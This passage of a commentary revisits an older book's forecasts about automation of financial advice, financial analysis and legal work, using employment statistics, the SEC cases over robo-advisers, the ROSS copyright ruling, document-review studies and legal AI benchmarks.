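Citi's forecast relied on the demand effect, with cheaper advice attracting millions of new clients. Wealthier clients would still want personal attention, and software would help advisers serve more of them. The American employment figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Personal Financial Advisors* and *Financial Analysts*, both updated in August 2026; from O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends* for 2024; and from the trade magazine Financial Advisor for 2018.

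| | 2018 | 2024 | 2025 | Projected for 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal financial advisers | 271,700 | 326,000 | 299,400 | 303,500 (+1%) |
| Financial analysts | 329,500 | – | 443,100 | 475,100 (+7%) |

Citi's figure of 27% growth over ten years is equivalent to 2.4% a year. The number of advisers grew faster than that between 2018 and 2024, by 3.1% a year, while robo-advisers were spreading. This period only partly overlaps with Citi's, but the growth supports its view that software and human advisers could grow together. Oppenheimer's doubts about Citi were misplaced for those years.

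The job count for 2025 is 26,600, or 8%, lower than for 2024, but the two figures come from different editions of the official projections, and a revised estimate could account for the gap. The drop in projected ten-year growth, from 10% in the earlier edition to 1% in the new one, is harder to dismiss. The Bureau of Labor Statistics now writes that AI tools may moderate demand for advisers, although it expects many people to keep using humans for complex decisions.

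The number of analysts grew more than reports about Kensho would have suggested. The 2025 total includes 66,000 financial risk specialists, whom the 2018 count may have left out. Without them there were still 377,200 analysts, 14% more than in 2018 and already above the 349,800 that the Bureau had then projected for 2028. Faster calculation apparently did not reduce the need for people to decide what to calculate and to explain the answer. Frey and Osborne at least got the order right when they rated analysts as harder to automate than advisers.

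Financial advisers were hardly becoming a luxury for the ultra-rich. The United States had about 300,000 of them, who would serve 15 million people even with only 50 clients each. The passage under Oppenheimer's heading is also milder than the heading. Meekings expected advisers to survive by serving clients with complicated businesses, or by specialising in property, art or wine. Garvey thought they would do better than algorithms wherever there was little public information, because an adviser can phone people, visit a building or consult a wine expert.

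There is still a sound economic idea behind the heading. People with modest savings can have a cheap service or a personal one, but seldom both. The median adviser earned $105,070 in 2025. To bring in that much by charging 0.25% on accounts of $44,000, an adviser would need about 950 clients, and nearly four meetings every working day to see each of them once a year. At 1%, about 240 clients would be enough.

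### Whose interests the software serves

Stein's best argument for robo-advice was that it is more honest. A human broker may be having a bad day, he said, or may earn more by selling one product than another. An algorithm follows written rules that somebody can audit, so conflicts of interest are much less likely.

Charles Schwab, one of the largest American brokers, built a conflict of interest into the rules of its robo-adviser, which launched in March 2015 and charged no advisory fee. Financial Advisor reported that every portfolio held between 6% and 29.4% in cash. Schwab moved this cash to its own bank, lent it out at a higher rate than it paid the clients, and kept the difference. The law firm Seward & Kissel puts Schwab's profit from this at almost $46 million by 2018.

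Schwab told clients that a disciplined method determined how much cash their portfolios held. According to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022), the company's own data showed that under most market conditions the cash would earn clients less for the same risk. The SEC's head of enforcement said the amount was "decided by how much money the company wanted to make". Schwab's subsidiaries paid $187 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings.

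The hidden cost is the share held in cash multiplied by the extra return it could have earned elsewhere. If 6% of a portfolio sits in cash that earns 5 percentage points less than the alternative, the client loses 0.3% a year. So even at the lowest cash level, a "free" service could cost more than Betterment's stated fee of 0.25%.

The SEC's case against Betterment involved carelessness more than greed. From 2016 to 2019, Betterment scanned accounts for tax losses only every other day, though it had promised daily scans, and two coding errors stopped the scans for some clients. The SEC found that these and related failures cost more than 25,000 accounts about $4 million in potential tax benefits, an average of at most $160 each. Betterment paid a $9 million penalty, also without admitting or denying the findings.

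Both cases weaken Stein's claim. Software applies its rules consistently, but its owner still chooses them, and one bad rule affects every client at once. His point about auditing was stronger. A fixed cash percentage is easier to check than thousands of private conversations between brokers and clients, provided that someone with the power to demand the company's internal analyses decides to investigate.

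### What language models change

The robo-advisers and analytical tools that Oppenheimer described were narrow. Betterment's questionnaire offered set answers, and Kensho matched questions to events and prices in its databases. A language model can read a company's accounts, draft an analyst's report, or ask a client what they mean by a comfortable retirement. By 2025, such models had passed mock versions of all three exams for the chartered financial analyst qualification, a leading one in the profession. Exam questions supply the relevant facts, but an adviser often has to discover that a client has forgotten a debt or disagrees with a spouse about when to retire. Language models can ask about these things too, so human advisers' advantage now lies more in trust and responsibility than in conversation.

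Goldman still appeared to need beginners in 2026, although drafting reports and updating spreadsheets are also how junior analysts learn the job, and banks might therefore be expected to hire fewer of them. It took on up to 2,500 graduates and other entry-level staff in the third quarter. Its total headcount rose by only 1,300, so departures among existing employees may have exceeded experienced hires by as many as 1,200. These figures are weak evidence about AI's effect either way, because Goldman routinely cuts 3% to 4% of its staff around that time of year, which would be 1,400 to 1,900 people.

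Garvey's reason for keeping human advisers has held up best of those Oppenheimer heard, because a language model still can't determine the condition of a building that nobody has inspected.

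## Legal research, document review and online legal services

Oppenheimer opens chapter 5 with BakerHostetler, an American law firm with 900 lawyers, which announced in 2016 that it had hired its first robot lawyer, Ross. The firm promised that nobody would lose a job, because Ross would only help the 50 lawyers in its bankruptcy department with research that recent graduates used to do. Oppenheimer doubts the promise. He adds that many people wondered whether Ross's makers would soon sell it as a humanoid to sit among the other lawyers.

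### What ROSS did and why it closed

ROSS was legal research software, which finds the statutes and past cases relevant to a legal question. Lawyers had long searched databases such as Westlaw and Lexis by keyword, which can miss a relevant case if the judge used different words. ROSS let them type a question in plain English and returned passages from a collection of about ten million court opinions, without writing any text of its own.

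*Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026), an opinion from the Third Circuit federal appeals court, describes how Ross trained the program. Contractors wrote about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages from court opinions, which they labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. The software learned from these examples which passages answer which questions. But the contractors based many of the questions on Westlaw's headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that its editors write for each opinion.

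Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, sued ROSS in 2020. That December, ROSS announced it would close, blaming the cost of the lawsuit. In February 2025, Judge Stephanos Bibas ruled that ROSS had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes and that fair use, which permits some unauthorised copying, did not excuse it. Claims Journal's *Thomson Reuters Wins AI Copyright 'Fair Use' Ruling Against One-Time Competitor* (2025) called this the first American ruling on fair use in an AI copyright case. The Third Circuit upheld the ruling on 29 September 2026, calling the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" in which ROSS had used a rival's material to compete with it. In November, ROSS asked the full court to rehear the case, according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*.

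ROSS's closure is poor evidence that software can't do legal research. Some law firms had switched from Westlaw to ROSS, and Thomson Reuters trained its own AI search tool on the same Westlaw headnotes. ROSS also prompted a forecast that has held up better than the product. Ryan Calo, a law professor whom Oppenheimer quotes, bet that working without such systems would eventually look as outdated as typing a legal opinion on a mechanical typewriter.

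### From keywords to language models

Document review means sorting a large set of documents to find those relevant to a lawsuit or a deal. McGinnis and Pearce, the law professors Oppenheimer relies on most in this chapter, expected software to take over this work early, along with legal research and predictions of who would win a case.

Suppose a carmaker has 100,000 documents, of which 5,000 are relevant to a lawsuit about faulty brakes. Its lawyers search for a few keywords and get 4,000 documents, 2,000 of them relevant. Precision is the share of retrieved documents that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant documents that the search retrieves:

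precision = 2,000 / 4,000 = 50%

recall = 2,000 / 5,000 = 40%

Half of what the lawyers read is irrelevant, and they miss 3,000 relevant documents, perhaps because the engineers wrote about "stopping distance" and never mentioned brakes. They then try a trained classifier, which returns 6,000 documents, 4,500 of them relevant. Precision rises to 75% and recall to 90%. The lawyers now miss 500 relevant documents instead of 3,000 and read 1,500 irrelevant ones instead of 2,000.

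A classifier learns from hand-labelled examples, as Frey and Osborne's algorithm did. A lawyer marks some documents as relevant or irrelevant, and the software gives more weight to words that are more common in the relevant ones. It then scores and ranks the remaining documents. In continuous active learning, the lawyer reads the highest-ranked documents next, the software learns from each new decision, and the review stops when relevant documents become rare. With a language model, the lawyer instead describes in plain language what counts as relevant, and the model applies the description to every document.

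Language models are not clearly better than classifiers at document review. The law firm Redgrave compared the two on 45,004 documents from the American opioid industry, and reported recall of 88% for the language model and 64% for the classifier. Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, showed that the comparison was uneven. Redgrave had counted the classifier's documents only if junior lawyers also marked them relevant, but had not applied this check to the language model's. With the check applied to both, recall was 64% for the classifier and 59.5% for the language model. Without it, the classifier's recall was 97%, but only because it had selected about three quarters of the collection.

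Cormack and Grossman also ran a classifier that learned from 2,000 labelled documents. It roughly matched the language model and took seconds on ordinary computers. This suggests that much of document review could already be automated before language models arrived. The result doesn't settle which technology is better, because Cormack and Grossman had helped develop the classifier method and the data come from a single case.

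McGinnis and Pearce argued that machines would make fewer mistakes than lawyers, who get tired and bored. The Redgrave data show that mistakes are hard to define. The junior lawyers rejected 34% of the documents that an expert considered relevant, and the expert rejected 61% of those the junior lawyers had accepted. Carelessness probably explains some of this disagreement, but reasonable people also differ about what is relevant. A recall of 90% therefore means the software found 90% of the documents one particular person would have chosen.

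### The forecasts and the number of jobs

McGinnis and Pearce's forecast about first drafts was for some time between 2024 and 2029. Daniel Siciliano, a law professor at Stanford, went further, saying that in 15 years two thirds of lawyers would not be practising, or at least not in the way they did then. That qualification makes his forecast very hard to prove wrong, since a lawyer who drafts contracts with a language model already practises differently.

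Oppenheimer also cites a 2016 estimate by the consultancy Deloitte that Britain had lost 31,000 legal jobs, mostly those of secretaries and assistants, and would lose another 114,000 over two decades. He doesn't mention that Deloitte also found the legal sector had gained about 80,000 jobs overall. The forecast has about ten years left to run. The number of practising solicitors in England and Wales has grown since Deloitte made it, but secretaries and assistants were always more at risk than solicitors.

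In *Can Robots Be Lawyers?*, law professor Dana Remus and economist Frank Levy used billing records to see how lawyers spent their time, and made a much smaller estimate. They calculated that lawyers' hours would fall by about 13% if firms adopted all the new legal technology at once, or by 2.5% a year if adoption took five years. The figure was so low partly because large firms had already automated or outsourced most document review, which took up only about 4% of their lawyers' time. A 13% cut in the hours needed for each service would leave total hours unchanged if clients responded by buying 15% more services.

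Legal employment in the United States has been closer to Remus and Levy's picture than to Siciliano's. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 793,000 lawyers' jobs in 2016 and 865,000 in 2024, an increase of 9%. Paralegals' jobs grew by almost a third, from about 286,000 to 376,000, although Frey and Osborne had put the occupation's probability of automation at 0.94. But the Bureau expected almost no growth in paralegals' jobs in the ten years after 2024.

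These figures, like most of the others, stop before the strongest models appeared. Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, found that law firms employed 4.1% more lawyers in 2024 than the 2010s trend predicted. Companies' legal departments employed 13.6% fewer than their trend predicted, but that trend was very steep, at 5.5% growth a year, and they still had more lawyers than in 2019. Over 93% of 2024 law graduates had jobs ten months later, a record according to the National Association for Law Placement. Large firms often choose recruits about two years in advance, so this partly reflects decisions made in 2022.

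Some firms have begun to cut jobs, citing AI as a reason. In November 2025, Clifford Chance, one of the largest British firms, planned to cut about 50 jobs in London, a tenth of its business-services staff there. These were support jobs in areas such as finance and human resources, so the cuts fit the British forecast better than they fit predictions about lawyers.

### How good the software has become

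Much of the best evidence on how AI affects legal work comes from studies of law students. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) randomly gave some students access to GPT-4. Those students worked much faster, but the quality of their work improved only slightly and inconsistently.

Newer tools improved quality too. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, a later randomised trial, students did six legal tasks with no AI, with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, or with Vincent AI, which looks up real legal sources before it answers. BABL AI's *Study Shows Legal AI Tools Can Improve Work Quality, Speed* reports 127 participants. Productivity rose in five of the six tasks, by about 38% to 115% with Vincent AI and 34% to 140% with o1-preview.

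Oppenheimer's chapter hardly considers that legal software might invent its sources. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up, and by the end of 2025 courts around the world had dealt with several hundred such filings. Software invents much less when it looks up real sources. Students using Vincent, which does this, made up about as much as students without AI, while those using o1-preview made up somewhat more. But a lawyer still has to check that a real case supports the argument.

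The same problem of checking appears in tests of the newest models. In Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), models receive a set of files and have to produce finished legal work, which other language models grade against a list of criteria. The best model in November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, met 96.3% of the criteria but passed only 27% of the tasks, because a pass requires meeting every one. If each criterion has an independent 96.3% chance of being right, the chance of getting *n* of them right is

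P = 0.963^n

which falls to about 27% when *n* is 35. Real errors aren't independent, but the formula explains how a very capable model can fail most tasks. The gap was similar in Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026), where the leading model in August scored 91% with partial credit and 55% without it.

A document that meets 96% of the requirements is a very good first draft, so McGinnis and Pearce were right about what software would be able to do. It is less certain that software now produces *most* first drafts. LawFuel's *Legal AI* (2026) reports a survey by LexisNexis UK, which sells legal software, in which 15% of lawyers at large commercial firms said they depended completely on AI. That suggests heavy use by a minority, but it is little evidence of how much the other 85% use AI. Many of them may use it every day without depending on it.

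If software writes the first drafts, young lawyers may not learn to write or judge them. A trial with about 100 students at the University of Minnesota offers some reassurance. According to Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*, students who used AI to summarise the law did better work, both on that task and on the next ones, when nobody had AI. When everyone later used AI to revise a memo, the weaker memos improved and the stronger ones got worse. However, the trial covered only one project, so it didn't measure the effects of working this way for five years.

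### Legal services without a lawyer

The online services in Oppenheimer's chapter were much simpler. LegalZoom asked customers a series of questions and put the answers into a standard document. A basic will cost $69, and a lawyer charging $300 an hour would have to write one in 14 minutes to match that price. Abraham Reich, co-chairman of the law firm Fox Rothschild, told Oppenheimer that such sites had not affected his firm, whose clients had more sophisticated problems.

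DoNotPay, which Joshua Browder founded at 19, wrote appeals against parking fines. Browder said it had contested 375,000 fines by the end of 2017, and he wanted to make legal services free for everyone. The company later charged a subscription and advertised a "robot lawyer". The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its service performed like a real lawyer. In February 2025 the agency ordered the company to pay $193,000 and to stop claiming that it did unless it had evidence.

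General-purpose language models may have done more than these companies to help people act without a lawyer. Zhang and colleagues examined civil cases in 89 American federal court districts, excluding prisoners' petitions. The share with at least one self-represented party stayed between 9.5% and 12.1% for almost two decades, then reached 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. Prisoners' petitions showed no such rise, and the increase was largest in several kinds of case that require a long complaint, such as civil rights suits. Both patterns are consistent with an effect of AI but don't prove it.

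Between 2022 and 2025, the number of cases with a self-represented party rose by about 19,000, and the number in which everyone had a lawyer rose by 36,000. The growth in self-representation therefore did not take an equal number of cases from lawyers. Household spending on legal services in 2025 was also 12% above its earlier trend. Many of the new litigants would probably have dropped the matter otherwise, and McGinnis and Pearce hoped cheap legal software would serve such people. However, Zhang and colleagues mention evidence that courts dismiss AI-assisted complaints more often. According to EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* (2026), models also met only 30% to 50% of the criteria for directing users to local services.

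Modria's software settled disputes between online shoppers and sellers. If a $500 guitar arrived cracked, the software checked the buyer's record of complaints and the delivery dates, and might offer a new guitar and a $50 voucher. Modria's president, Scott Carr, said that 90% of 60 million disputes ended without a human mediator, and that in five or ten years the software would probably handle every stage of any dispute. Oppenheimer asked why it shouldn't then settle disputes between husband and wife. One reason is that a divorce court may have to decide which parent is telling the truth and enforce an order that one of them strongly opposes, whereas a shop can pay for a new guitar.

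The ten-year period in Carr's prediction ends by 2028, and people still make the final decision in most serious disputes. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that the parties argue entirely in writing. It drafts a decision that a human arbitrator must review and approve. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes a randomised trial on the review of court debt cases in which the defendant never responded. Reviewers with AI were faster and more accurate.

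Oppenheimer thought lawyers would probably fail to keep others out of the legal market. American states prohibit anyone without the required licence from giving legal advice or services, and most also bar non-lawyers from owning law firms. These rules have loosened only in some places. Arizona dropped its ownership ban in 2021, and in February 2025 its supreme court let KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, open a law firm there. Oppenheimer had called such an expansion only a matter of time, since the big accounting firms charged fixed fees and already sold legal services in Britain, Australia and Mexico. He was right that they would enter the American market, but KPMG did so through a licensed firm that employs lawyers.

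### The lawyers who were supposed to last

McGinnis and Pearce predicted that machines would not take over the work of four groups of lawyers: superstars, specialists in fast-changing areas of law, those who argue in court, and those whose clients value a personal relationship.

Revenue at the 100 largest American law firms rose by 13% in 2025, according to Zhang and colleagues, while billable hours at the 50 with available data rose by only 0.1%. One possible explanation is that routine work is moving to cheaper firms. If a firm bills 50 hours at $1,200 and 50 at $800, its average rate is $1,000. If it loses 30 of the cheaper hours, the average rises to $1,086 even if no client pays a higher rate. The firm may then raise its prices too, because the remaining clients care less about cost. But this shift began well before language models. Midsize firms' hours also grew by about 5% in the second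 half of 2025, so lawyers outside the largest firms were not short of work.

Specialists have had more mixed results. Oppenheimer argued that lawyers who follow new legislation closely would keep an advantage because machines have better information about the past than the present. A language model with a search tool can now read a new law on the day it comes out, so the specialist's remaining advantage is unpublished information, such as what an official said in private. Tax law changes constantly, yet large firms' tax hours in 2025 were below their 2019 level, as were their patent hours. Specializing was not enough to protect demand, though AI probably didn't start the decline, since much of it came before 2022.

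Part of Oppenheimer's case for trial lawyers was that robots were a long way from arguing in court, or at least from doing so as eloquently as people. Hackenburg and colleagues' *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) reports experiments in which AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. A judge or jury is a different audience, bound by rules of evidence and listening to an opponent who rebuts each side's arguments. Still, AI's advantage over champion debaters leaves little reason to think that eloquence itself will protect advocates.

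The rules about who may speak in court protect lawyers better. In American federal courts, people may argue their own case or have a lawyer do it, and companies generally need a lawyer. In 2023, Browder planned to have DoNotPay feed arguments to a defendant through an earpiece, but he gave up after warnings that he could be prosecuted. In March 2025, a man representing himself before a New York appeals court played a video of an AI-generated speaker, and the judges stopped it within seconds. Courts could change these rules, but they would first have to decide whom to punish for a machine's misleading statements.

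Advocates also do much work that isn't speaking. For *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), Cheong, Liu and colleagues interviewed 17 people who work in American public defence. The interviewees saw the most promise for AI in going through evidence, such as large volumes of digital records, and the least in courtroom representation and defence strategy. Some bias is likely because they were describing their own jobs, but they were willing to hand over a large part of the work.

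Trusted counsellors have the strongest claim to remain needed as AI improves. McGinnis and Pearce pointed to their ability to see a client's long-term interests when anger or confusion gets in the way. A furious business partner who wants to sue may need someone to say no, and is more likely to listen to a lawyer who has been right before and is answerable for the advice. This claim doesn't depend on lawyers giving better answers than AI. In Stanford University's *AI outperforms law professors in blind study* (2026), 16 professors compared answers to students' contract law questions without knowing who had written them. They preferred the AI's answer to a colleague's 75% of the time, and flagged 3.5% of AI answers as harmful to learning, against 12% of the professors' answers.
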